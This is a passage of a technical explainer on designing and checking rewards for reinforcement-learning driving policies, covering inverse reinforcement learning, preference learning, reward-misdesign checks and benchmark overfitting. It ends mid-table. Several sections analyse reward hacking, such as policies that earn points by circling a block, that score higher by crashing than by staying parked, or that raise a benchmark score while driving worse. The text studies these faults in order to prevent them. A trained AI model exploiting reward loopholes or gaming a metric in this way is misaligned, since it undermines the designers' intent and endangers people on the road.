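At each point in training, the objective is still a weighted sum, but training finds the weight. The designer has to choose the cost and the limit, and a collision rate is easier to discuss than a weight. If training succeeds, the policy meets the limit on average across the simulator's scenes, but that doesn't guarantee the safety of any individual drive. The policy can also exceed the limit during training, and training with neural networks isn't guaranteed to succeed. Rare events remain a problem because 1,000 drives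 at exactly the permitted rate will often contain no collisions and sometimes two or three.

**Ranked rules.** *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method from the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule gives each outcome a violation score of zero or more, such as the time spent above the speed limit. A rulebook ranks some or all of the rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

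Suppose the car can either squeeze past the double-parked van within its lane or cross the line and leave plenty of room. Crossing is better if clearance ranks above lane-keeping, and squeezing past is better if lane-keeping ranks higher. If neither ranks above the other, the rulebook leaves the choice open. Censi and colleagues consider this useful because a regulator could settle the important priorities and leave the rest to the manufacturer.

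A rulebook ranks driving rules by priority, so no gain on a lower rule can make up for a worse violation of a higher one. Adding a rule at the bottom never reverses a preference that the rulebook has already settled. The designer must still define what counts as a violation of each rule and justify the order. One example ranks avoiding crashes that would be the car's fault above avoiding crashes that others cause. If a collision is unavoidable, the car then hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into oncoming traffic.

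Rulebooks were designed for planners that compare whole paths, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward. Four yes-or-no rules can have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, which preserve their ranking because each weight exceeds the sum of the lower ones. When violations vary continuously, no fixed weights will always preserve the ranking, because a tiny violation of the top rule can count for less than a large violation of a lower one. Uncertainty causes another problem. If the top rule is to minimise the probability of a collision, standing still ranks above any movement that adds even the slightest risk. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning method that can avoid this by giving each ranked goal a threshold, but someone has to choose the thresholds.

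Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide the policy in two. A learned part chooses what they call desires, which aim at comfortable driving. A planner that does not learn then looks for a path that serves those desires within hard safety constraints. For example, the learned part might choose to pass a van before an oncoming car arrives, but the planner will keep the car behind the van if no path for passing meets the constraints. They also suggested starting the learned part with imitation and improving it by reinforcement learning, two years before CIRL did so in CARLA.

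With this design, a badly chosen reward can make the car drive hesitantly or rudely, but it can't override the constraints. This is a stronger guarantee than an average over simulated drives, but it holds only if the car perceives its surroundings correctly and other road users stay within the limits that the constraints assume. The designer has to write down those assumptions and decide what the car does when no path satisfies the constraints. Assuming that any oncoming driver may suddenly accelerate makes passing the van safer, but on a busy street the car might never get past it.

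## Learning the reward from recorded drivers

Weighted sums, constraints and ranked rules all require someone to specify the trade-offs in good driving. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) say that they can drive competently but doubt that they could specify a reward for driving well. They propose demonstrating the driving instead and having an algorithm infer the weights.

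This approach, inverse reinforcement learning, has four steps:

1. Choose features, which are numbers that describe a drive, such as the time lost or the distance to the nearest car.
2. Record people driving and compute the features of their drives.
3. Find weights under which the recorded driving scores at least as well as the alternatives.
4. Train a policy on the weighted sum, or use the sum to choose among planned paths.

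To check whether a set of weights fits the recordings, an algorithm has to know what driving those weights reward. Most algorithms therefore alternate between adjusting the reward and working out the behaviour it leads to, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains.

### Many rewards fit the same driving

Ng and Russell worked out which rewards fit a given behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Suppose the number of states is finite and R lists the reward for being in each of them. Label the actions so that the expert's choice is called a₁ in every state, and let the matrix P with subscript a hold the probabilities that action a leads from one state to another. The expert's expected returns V then satisfy V = R + γPV, with P for action a₁, which gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹R. The expert's behaviour is optimal if no other action leads to better states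 on average:

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every other action }a\text{, in every state}$$

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because no way of driving is then better than any other. If a reward R passes, so does 10R, and so does the sum of any two rewards that pass. Several sensible rewards can also fit the same recording. A driver who stays at 50 km/h may want to avoid a fine, save fuel or keep her distance from a lorry ahead. Rewards based on these three motives all fit the recording, but they predict different driving once the lorry turns off.

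Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the expert's behaviour from everything else. This rules out the zero reward, but it is a heuristic. A driver may be almost indifferent between two lanes, and the recordings don't show that she strongly preferred the one she chose.

### Matching average features

Abbeel and Ng showed that a policy can do as well as the expert even if nobody finds the expert's true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), and define the feature expectations of a policy as

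$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The expected return is then w·μ(π). If the policy's feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's, μ with subscript E, then for any weights of length at most 1

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\le\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

The true weights are among those covered, so the policy's true return is also within ε of the expert's.

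To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one. It then finds the reward weights under which the expert scores higher than every policy found so far by the largest possible margin, and uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy on the reward those weights define. It repeats these two steps until the margin falls below ε. A person can then pick one of the resulting policies, or the algorithm can compute a mixture of them.

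The theory asks for many demonstrations. With k features between 0 and 1, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ if the number of recorded drives is at least

$$\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

For 15 features, 95 per cent confidence and an error of a tenth of the highest possible return, that is about 19,000 drives. Abbeel and Ng found a single two-minute drive enough for each style they tried. Their simulated car drove on a motorway at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the rest of the traffic, and could use any of three lanes or the ground on either side. The 15 features recorded its lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the two researchers demonstrated each style, and some styles were deliberately dangerous.

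| Demonstrated style | Share of time in collision, driver | Same, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hits as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Drives beside the road, returns to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Keeps to the middle lane, ignores other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The last two drivers collided equally often, one on purpose and one through indifference. The learned weights clearly reward collisions for the deliberate driver and barely reward them for the indifferent one. However, the theory doesn't guarantee that the weights will make sense, and Abbeel and Ng chose the final policy for each style by inspection. The table also shows how much the learned reward depends on the demonstrator, since the method learned to reward crashing as readily as to penalize it.

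### Maximum entropy

Real drivers are inconsistent. The same person may wait behind a double-parked van on Monday and squeeze past on Tuesday, so no single best path matches her average features, while many different mixtures of paths do. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture that matches the averages and otherwise spreads probability as evenly as possible. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a trajectory ζ with total features f is

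$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{\sum_{\zeta'}e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}}}$$

where θ holds the weights. Trajectories with equal scores are equally likely, and one more point of score makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Training raises the log-probability of the recorded trajectories, and its gradient is the drivers' average features minus the model's.

Suppose drivers behind the van take one of three actions, and each action has two features with values between 0 and 1: the time lost and the closeness to oncoming traffic.

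| Trajectory | (Time lost, closeness) | Drivers | Model at zero weights | After one step | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls out at once | (0, 1) | 10% | 33% | 23% | 5% |
| Waits for a clear road | (1, 0) | 80% | 33% | 45% | 75% |
| Takes a medium gap | (0.5, 0.5) | 10% | 33% | 32% | 20% |

The drivers' average time lost is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85, and their average closeness is 0.15. With zero weights the model treats all three trajectories alike, so both of its averages are 0.5. The gradient is

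$$(0.85,\;0.15)-(0.5,\;0.5)=(0.35,\;-0.35)$$

With a step size of one, this becomes the new set of weights. The three trajectories now score −0.35, 0.35 and 0. Raising e to these scores gives 0.70, 1.42 and 1, which add up to 3.12, so the probability of waiting is 1.42 / 3.12, or 45 per cent. Training repeats these steps until the model's average features match the drivers'. The final probabilities still differ from the drivers' 10, 80 and 10 per cent, because training matches average features and these features are too coarse to reproduce every frequency.

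The weights end at about (1.34, −1.34), but only the difference between them, 2.68, affects the fit. The two features add up to 1 in every trajectory, so adding the same number to both weights changes all three scores equally and leaves the probabilities the same. The positive weight on lost time therefore doesn't show that drivers enjoy losing time, and more recordings of these three manoeuvres would never show whether they do or whether they dislike being close to other cars.

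The choice matters when the street is empty. The car can then pass without losing time or coming close to anyone, which gives it features (0, 0).

| Weights on (time lost, closeness) | Score for waiting | Score for passing on an empty street |
|---|---|---|
| (1.34, −1.34) | 1.34 | 0 |
| (0, −2.68) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −3.68) | −1 | 0 |

All three sets of weights fit the recordings equally well, but a car using the first would wait behind the van even with nobody coming. Training arrived at the first set only because it started from zero. To choose between the sets, engineers need recordings in which time and closeness vary separately, such as drivers passing vans on empty streets. Maximum entropy therefore determines which mixture of trajectories to predict, but it doesn't always determine the reward.

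### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the routes drivers choose through a city. They collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks and matched it to a network of over 300,000 road segments around Pittsburgh. Each route had 22 features, including the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left and right turns. After discarding short, circular and noisy trips, they trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

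| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips with at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Largest margin over other routes | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Probabilities set at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Comparing whole routes avoids a bias in the junction-by-junction method. Suppose three routes to the destination have the same score, but two of them share their first road. Maximum entropy gives each route a third of the probability. If the model instead divides the probability at each junction, the separate route gets half and the two that share a road get a quarter each.

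The improvement over the junction method is small but statistically significant. The weights are also readable because Ziebart and colleagues could convert them into seconds. For example, each road segment carries a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds, which discourages routes made up of many short streets. The model never controls the car, so these results don't show how close to pass a van. Route choice is also a favourable case for inferring what people want, because taxi drivers know their city and repeat the same kind of choice thousands of times.

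### Learned rewards on Las Vegas roads

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) applied the maximum-entropy formula to a planner that drove on real roads. The planner, DriveIRL, comes from the self-driving company Motional and learns only how to score paths. Hand-written software generates 50 to 150 candidate paths along the route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A safety filter then checks whether the car could follow each candidate for one second, then brake firmly, and stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle braked hard. A small network scores the candidates that pass, and the car follows the best one.

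The training data came from 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours of expert driving in central Las Vegas. The team left out lane changes because it mainly wanted the planner to learn to follow traffic. It compared DriveIRL with the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model in 3,000 test scenes with log replay. Safety, comfort and progress are scored from 0 to 1, and the distance from the human's path includes a penalty for differences in heading.

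| Planner | Safety | Comfort | Progress | Distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.930 | 0.815 | 0.971 | 2.20 |
| DriveIRL without filter | 0.916 | 0.830 | 0.986 | 2.35 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.891 | 0.898 | 0.987 | 4.48 |
| Constant speed in lane | 0.669 | 0.992 | 0.902 | 3.96 |

With the learned reward, the car drove much more like a human and slightly more safely than with the rule, but less comfortably. Part of the drop in comfort may come from the test, which exaggerated jerk by moving the car exactly along each new plan.

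Without the filter, DriveIRL drove 8.8 of 11 miles on the Las Vegas Strip. The safety operator took over where the test rules required it, such as in construction zones, and twice because the car behaved badly. With the filter, DriveIRL drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and every takeover was mandatory. These drives show that the planner can work in dense traffic, but they are far too short to estimate a crash rate or to credit the filter with the improvement.

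Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) kept the learned scoring in *TreeIRL* but replaced the fixed candidates with a tree search, which explores sequences of actions to find safe paths. As in DriveIRL, the learned reward then picks the safe path that a person would be most likely to drive. The researchers tested the planner on more than 500 miles of Las Vegas roads and reported the best overall balance of safety, progress, comfort and human-likeness among the planners they compared.

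### Adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, dispenses with a list of weighted features. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell recorded driving from the policy's rollouts. If D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from a human, its training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$$

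The policy receives a higher reward when the discriminator assigns a higher probability, D(s, a), that its action came from a human driver. One such reward is −log(1 − D(s, a)). Suppose braking gently at a certain distance from a van makes up 3 per cent of the recorded driving but only 1 per cent of the policy's. The best possible discriminator then gives this action a probability of 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, which yields a reward of 1.39. An action equally common in both has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.69, so training makes gentle braking more common.

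Like other closed-loop methods, GAIL lets the policy learn to recover from its own errors. MGAIL also uses a model of how the car moves to calculate, during training, how a change in steering now would affect the discriminator's later estimates. It failed less often than behaviour cloning on Waymo's hardest scenes.

The discriminator is still a poor substitute for a reward because it measures the difference between human driving and one particular policy. If that policy matched the recordings perfectly, the best discriminator would output 0.5 everywhere, and a new policy trained on it would learn nothing. Engineers also cannot use it to determine how much delay a metre of clearance is worth. And since it scores only resemblance, it may respond to a harmless quirk of the simulated controller as strongly as to a near miss.

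### Comparisons of trajectories

Instead of inferring preferences from what people drive, researchers can ask them which of two trajectories is better. The usual model gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two trajectories to choose from. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that 73 per cent of judgements will favour A. Developers train a reward model by adjusting r until these predictions fit the judgements, as they also do for language models. The pairs can include bad driving that no expert would demonstrate. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (2023) collected people's preferences about the realism of simulated road users and used them to fine-tune traffic models.

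Much of the recent work on driving policies uses the term "human feedback" for something simpler, a reward computed from recorded human driving. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) present TrajHF, a system for training a car to drive in a particular style. They collect human driving in that style, such as aggressive overtaking. The imitation policy proposes several trajectories for each recorded scene, and the reward is the negative distance from the human's trajectory, with an extra penalty for distance at the end point. GRPO then raises the probability of the closer trajectories, while a behaviour cloning term helps preserve the policy's general ability.

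In this system, people choose the examples, and the reward is an ordinary distance. Like the imitation loss, it therefore scores a dangerous error the same as a harmless one of the same size. Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning made the trajectories more aggressive, as intended, and that the system scored 93.95 on NAVSIM, well above other methods. However, they attribute that score to their network design, so it is poor evidence for the value of feedback. *DriveDPO* (2025) objects that TrajHF adjusts style without explicitly considering safety.

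Other systems do use comparisons, but software makes them. In *VL-DPO* (2026), a motion-prediction model first imitates the trajectory that human raters liked best in each scene. A vision-language model then produces pairs of better and worse trajectories, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses them to adjust the policy without a separate reward model. The paper reports an improvement over imitating the best-rated trajectory alone, and the car doesn't need the vision-language model while driving. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores candidate trajectories with an offline evaluator and sorts them into three groups at thresholds of −0.6 and −1.0. It argues that rankings are more dependable than exact scores, which are noisy. But the rankings still depend on thresholds that someone had to choose, and they will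 miss any danger that the evaluator fails to penalise.

A recording contains one trajectory per scene and no rating of any alternative, so Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, add alternatives with quality scores. They use the good ones as extra examples for the planner and the whole range, good and bad, to train a scorer. Their planner came first on the original NAVSIM test among the compared planners trained on NAVSIM data alone. A version with more training data also led the compared methods in HUGSIM, a closed-loop test, so the benefit does not seem to be confined to open-loop scoring, although the extra data may explain part of that lead.

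Takeovers by safety drivers provide human judgements with little extra work. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) trains a trajectory scorer on them. It labels the six seconds before a takeover as bad examples, and uneventful autonomous driving and the human's driving after a takeover as good ones. This avoids comparing the human's trajectory with the car's unfinished plan, whose outcome is unknown. The labels are still crude. Applied to unsorted takeovers from DriveIRL's road test, the same rule would penalise ordinary driving on the approach to every construction zone. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes a related system by Hu and colleagues, which uses takeovers to refine safety constraints rather than a score.

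### How much hand design remains

Phan-Minh and colleagues write that DriveIRL avoids hand-crafting detailed features and tuning weights. The claim about weights is fair, but people designed the features in detail. The features include the time to collision at six points along the path, the maximum jerk compared with thresholds spaced 0.5 m/s³ apart, and information about any vehicle within 20 metres ahead. Removing the time to collision raised the collision measure from 0.001 to 0.055 on 1,000 validation scenes. Removing the feature that compares the planned path with the car's recent movement lowered comfort from 0.840 to 0.697. A learned reward can't depend on anything its inputs leave out, so people still decide what matters in driving when they choose the features.

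Drivers' faults are a problem when they are systematic. Maximum entropy treats occasional lapses as noise, so a planner that always takes the highest-scoring trajectory can be more consistent than the recorded drivers. In the van example, it would wait every time, although the drivers waited only 80 per cent of the time. But if most drivers in a city follow too closely, the learned reward will treat short gaps as normal. Engineers can use recordings of skilled drivers only, or rank drivers by skill and look for a reward that preserves the ranking, but both methods require them to define skill.

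Processing the recordings can introduce bad examples as well. DriveIRL learns from the candidate path nearest to the human's, and that candidate may be unsafe even when the human's path was safe. When the team didn't remove unsafe candidates first, the collision measure rose from 0.001 to 0.036. The hand-written definition of safety therefore shaped the reward during training, as well as filtering paths while the car is driving.

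The lack of recorded crashes is less of a problem here than in behaviour cloning, provided the alternatives include crashes. Suppose a collision feature is 0 in every recorded drive and the model gives crashing trajectories a total probability of 1 per cent. The gradient for the collision weight is 0 − 0.01 = −0.01, and the weight keeps falling for as long as the model gives crashes any probability. How far it falls depends on when training stops, not on how bad the drivers thought a crash would be. Scraping a kerb and hitting a pedestrian may both be absent from the recordings, so they can't be used to learn how much worse one is than the other. The crashes in the alternatives are also only predictions. DriveIRL assumes that pedestrians keep walking at the same speed in the same direction, so a path that would hit someone who suddenly steps into the road can be classed as safe.

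How well a learned reward transfers to new situations depends on what its features describe. Ziebart and colleagues learned weights for road types and turns, so they could score streets that no taxi in their data had used. DriveIRL's data contained no lane changes, so its reward has no sound basis for judging how much room to leave when overtaking. A neural network will still score such a manoeuvre, and the score may be wrong without any visible sign.

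Reinforcement learning makes such errors more dangerous than planning does. DriveIRL scores at most a few hundred paths. All of them return to the route, and most resemble ordinary driving. A policy that trains for millions of steps has far more opportunity for reward hacking. Tomov and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as a possible extension of TreeIRL, but the Las Vegas road tests used learned rewards only to choose among paths that other software had proposed.

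## Checking a reward for errors

Engineers need to know what kind of driving a reward encourages before they train a policy on it for millions of steps, whether they wrote the reward or learned it from recordings. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for this, most of which need only the reward's formula and some arithmetic.

### The eight checks

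A reward that fails any of checks 1 to 4 is faulty. One that fails any of checks 5 to 8 may be faulty and needs a closer look.

1. Look for shaping, which means rewarding a way of driving rather than an outcome. Staying near the lane centre is an example. The reward fails unless its designers used a method known to be safe or have a persuasive argument that the term does no harm.
2. Pick two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way and compute both returns. The reward fails if the worse drive has the higher return.
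3. Work out what risk of a crash the reward accepts in exchange for progress, and compare it with the risk people accept.
4. Watch trained policies for repeated bad behaviour. Take a rollout that shows it, change the rollout just enough to remove it, and compute both returns. If the original scores higher, the policy has probably found a loophole.
5. List the outcomes that matter to passengers and everyone else, and look for any that the reward leaves out.
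6. Look for terms that measure the same outcome twice. For example, a collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car.
7. Ask how the designers chose the terms and weights. If they adjusted them until a trained policy drove well, the reward may suit only the algorithm, scenes and training time they used.
8. Write down the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step and everything that ends a rollout. If a publication leaves some of these out, its authors may not have thought them through.

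The shaping check applies even to rewards for behaviour that is usually good driving, such as keeping to the lane centre, because a policy can collect these points at the expense of something that matters. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Fuel, by contrast, is a real cost, so if its weight is right, a policy that gives up a little speed to save fuel is better overall.

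### What the checks found in 2021

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading conferences and journals. They studied ten in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors.

| Finding | Papers |
|---|---|
| Clearly used shaping | 13 of 19 |
| Gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked | 7 of the 9 they could test |
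| Required safer driving than a drunk teenager's | 0 of the same 9 |
| Designed the reward by trial and error | 8 of the 8 whose authors described the process |
| Described the whole problem thoroughly | 1 of 10 |

These figures cover research published up to about 2020, so they can't be used to judge current systems. One of the seven rewards that favoured crashing was for a racing game. The returns depend on assumptions about speed and route length, but the errors are so large that other reasonable assumptions would hardly change the result.

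The only problem described thoroughly was in the reward of *CIRL*, the early two-stage system. The reward included the car's speed in km/h, added every tenth of a second, so driving one kilometre at 60 km/h earned 36,000 points. The penalty for a collision was 100 points, less than the car earned in two tenths of a second at that speed. A car that crashed halfway earned 18,000 points, and after losing 100 for the collision and 1,000 for a second in the oncoming lane, it still had 16,900, compared with zero for a parked car.

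### The crash rate a reward accepts

Suppose a reward gives r points per kilometre, deducts C for a collision and gives a parked car nothing. On a trip of L kilometres, a successful drive earns rL and a drive that crashes halfway earns rL/2 − C. If a car completes n trips for every one that ends in a crash, driving has the same total return as staying parked when

$$n\,rL+\frac{rL}{2}-C=0$$

The car covers n + ½ trips per crash, so the distance per crash at this point is

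$$\left(n+\tfrac12\right)L=\frac{C}{r}$$

On a 10 km trip with a reward of r = 1 point per km and a crash penalty of C = 100, success earns 10 points and a crash halfway earns −95, so 9.5 successful trips offset one crash. Those trips and the unfinished one total 100 km. Under this reward, a car therefore earns more by driving than by staying parked only if it crashes less than once per 100 km.

The collision penalty must be 500,000 times the reward for a kilometre to raise the threshold to one crash per 500,000 km. With r = 1, crashing halfway then gives a total reward of −499,995, while success still gives 10.

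Crashing halfway through a trip scores higher than staying parked whenever C/r is less than half the trip's length. This happens easily when the reward is given per second or per simulator step. In the example of the double-parked van, the car earned 1 point per second and lost 10 for a collision. At 36 km/h it earned 100 points per kilometre, so 100 metres of driving was enough to offset a collision.

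With a penalty for waiting, driving can outscore staying parked even when crashes are more frequent. If the parked car in the 10 km example loses 5 points for wasted time, six successful trips make up for one crash, so a policy that crashes every 65 km scores at least as well as one that stays parked.

Only two of the nine rewards in the survey ranked parking above crashing, and both also penalized lost time. Under the first, for crossing intersections with a blocked view, a car that crashed every 0.11 km would score as well as a parked one. The second, for driving through crowds, penalized a collision by at least 500 points, but a car that crashed every 1.02 km would still score as well as a parked one. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk drivers aged 16 or 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that.

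A policy trained on such a reward won't necessarily crash every kilometre, because it still gains by avoiding any crash that it can avoid without losing progress. The weights matter when driving more safely means making less progress. With r = 1 and C = 100, an extra 100 metres of progress justifies a crash risk of up to 1 in 1,000. With C = 500,000, the limit is 1 in 5 million.

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every term in money, so that the weights have a meaning outside the simulator. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth one dollar, a reward that counted only travel and deaths would break even at one death per 11.6 million km. Injuries, damage and delays would also need prices.

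### When a large penalty keeps the car parked

The usual objection to large penalties is that the car will learn not to move. If a policy crashes once per 100 km and each crash subtracts 500,000 points, driving loses a net average of 4,999 points per kilometre. A policy that drives this badly is right to stay parked, but it then gets no practice at driving.

Starting from a competent policy, which the imitation stage can provide, helps but may not be enough. At one crash per 10,000 km, driving still loses 49 points per kilometre, and it breaks even only at the target of one crash per 500,000 km. Until then, an imitation term or a KL penalty can keep the car moving, because the recorded drivers rarely stopped without a reason.

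The other reply is to start with a low penalty and raise it during training. With a penalty of 50, the policy that crashes every 100 km earns half a point per kilometre on average, so driving still earns it a reward. As the policy improves, the engineers raise the penalty to its full value. The low early penalty is a form of shaping, but it ends before training does. A Lagrange multiplier works in almost the opposite way, because it rises as long as the policy crashes too often.

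Knox and colleagues propose this schedule but do not test it. If the policy stops improving at one crash per 10,000 km, it will again learn to park under any penalty above 10,000. Very rare crashes with very large penalties also make learning erratic, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned.

### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Designers use shaping because a reward that arrives only at the end of a long drive teaches slowly. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a way to add hints without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a function Φ that gives every state a value, and adds to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the term

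$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a rollout of T steps, all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is zero in every state that ends a rollout, the sum is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the car started, so the shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and keeps their ranking the same.

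For example, suppose there is no discounting and Φ is the number of metres of the route that the car has completed. The car gains a point for each metre and loses them all when the rollout ends, so if it crashes after 500 metres, it keeps none of the 500 points it gained. The points help the policy learn to move forward, but only the arrival bonus and the collision penalty affect how complete drives rank. With an ordinary progress reward, the car would keep the 500 points after the crash, which is why crashing scored higher than parking in most of the rewards surveyed.

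This kind of shaping also removes a well-known loophole. Suppose a reward gives a point for every metre towards the destination and deducts nothing for metres away from it. A car that circles a block, driving 100 metres towards the destination and 100 metres back, earns 100 points per lap and can keep earning them without ever arriving. With the function Φ from the previous example, the car also loses 100 points per lap, so its net gain is zero.

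Knox and colleagues found no such blatant loophole in the published driving rewards, and they suspect that trial and error had removed any before publication. They found a subtle one in the racing game, where the reward favoured the middle of the track and so kept the car from taking the fastest line through bends.

Even a reward for real progress can rank drives badly. If the reward is the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most passengers would prefer the second.

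### Trial and error in recent work

*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how such a reward develops. The researchers trained cars on a simulated three-lane motorway. With a large reward for speed, the cars learned only to accelerate and soon crashed. With a smaller one, they learned to change lanes but kept switching between empty lanes. The researchers noticed both faults by watching the cars, and stopped the switching with a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane. That reward is itself shaping, and it could discourage a car from moving left to give a broken-down vehicle more room.

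*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) automates much of this process. A vision-language model writes the reward code, and the system scores each reward by how often the policy trained on it completes its task. The system can test many more rewards than a person could, but the one it selects may work only in the scenes used to select it. The success rate also doesn't measure how comfortable or lawful the successful drives were.

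Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune a shaping reward that they keep separate from the true reward, and they may correct the true reward when they see from a policy's behaviour that they measured the wrong outcome.

### Policies that depend on simulated traffic

A reward can look sound until the traffic changes. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by self-play and tested it in 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings, changing only the software that drove the other cars. A drive scored zero if the policy caused a collision, left the road or missed its goal. Otherwise, the score depended on comfort and lane-keeping.

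| Planner | Self-play traffic | Rule-based traffic (IDM) | Traffic learned by imitation | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| IDM | 20.5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 12.1 |
| PDM-Closed | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| Imitation policy (SMART) | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the self-play policy has overfitted to its training opponents. Its score falls whenever the traffic is unfamiliar, but some of the loss must come from harder traffic, because rule-based traffic lowers its score by 22 per cent and lowers the score of IDM, which has not trained with any traffic, by 27 per cent. The best evidence for overfitting comes from the traffic learned by imitation, where the self-play policy's score falls by 19 per cent while the scores of PDM-Closed and SMART rise. Even so, the self-play policy has the highest score in every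 column.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) makes a similar change to nuPlan, replacing the rule-based cars with learned ones that can change lanes and make room for others. The IDM planner's score dropped from 72.4 to 70.8 in one set of tests and from 62.3 to 57.5 in another. If a trained policy's score drops much more than the IDM planner's under the same change, the policy has probably learned to exploit the old traffic.

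### Benchmark scores as rewards

Many teams now use a benchmark's score as the reward. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the rest of a policy's driving. The first version of the NAVSIM score gives no weight to driving in the right direction, which they confirmed by building 42 pairs of paths that differed in direction but hardly at all in safety, comfort or progress. The wrong-way paths covered an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, yet the mean difference in score within a pair was only 0.00002.

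They then compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Jitter is the total change from one turn to the next along a planned path, so a wavering path has more jitter.

| Model | NAVSIM score | Right direction | Lane-keeping | Jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
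| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

ReCogDrive's score rose while its direction, lane-keeping and smoothness got worse. Qwen-Drive shows a milder version of the same pattern, although its change in direction could be due to chance. NoRD improved on every measure, so using the score as a reward doesn't necessarily make the other measures worse. It had more room for improvement, and it can only choose from a fixed list of paths derived from human driving, which may have kept its paths smooth.

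Pass-or-fail reward terms also hide declines in quality that are too small to cause a failure. Fewer than 2 in 1,000 plans failed NAVSIM's comfort test, so the reward contained almost no information about how to make an acceptable ride smoother. On nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised the overall score of a planner called Plan-R1 but also slightly raised its highest jerk. Zhu and colleagues found this increase by measuring jerk directly. In tests without reactive traffic, the comfort term did not clearly change.

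The most striking test changed how the car followed its plans. The models drove through 288 difficult scenes in a simulator that supplied a new camera view every half second. In one setting, a controller and a model of the car's motion followed each plan, which smoothed out abrupt changes. In the other, the simulator moved the car exactly along the plan. The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning.

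| Model | With a controller | Exact playback |
|---|---|---|
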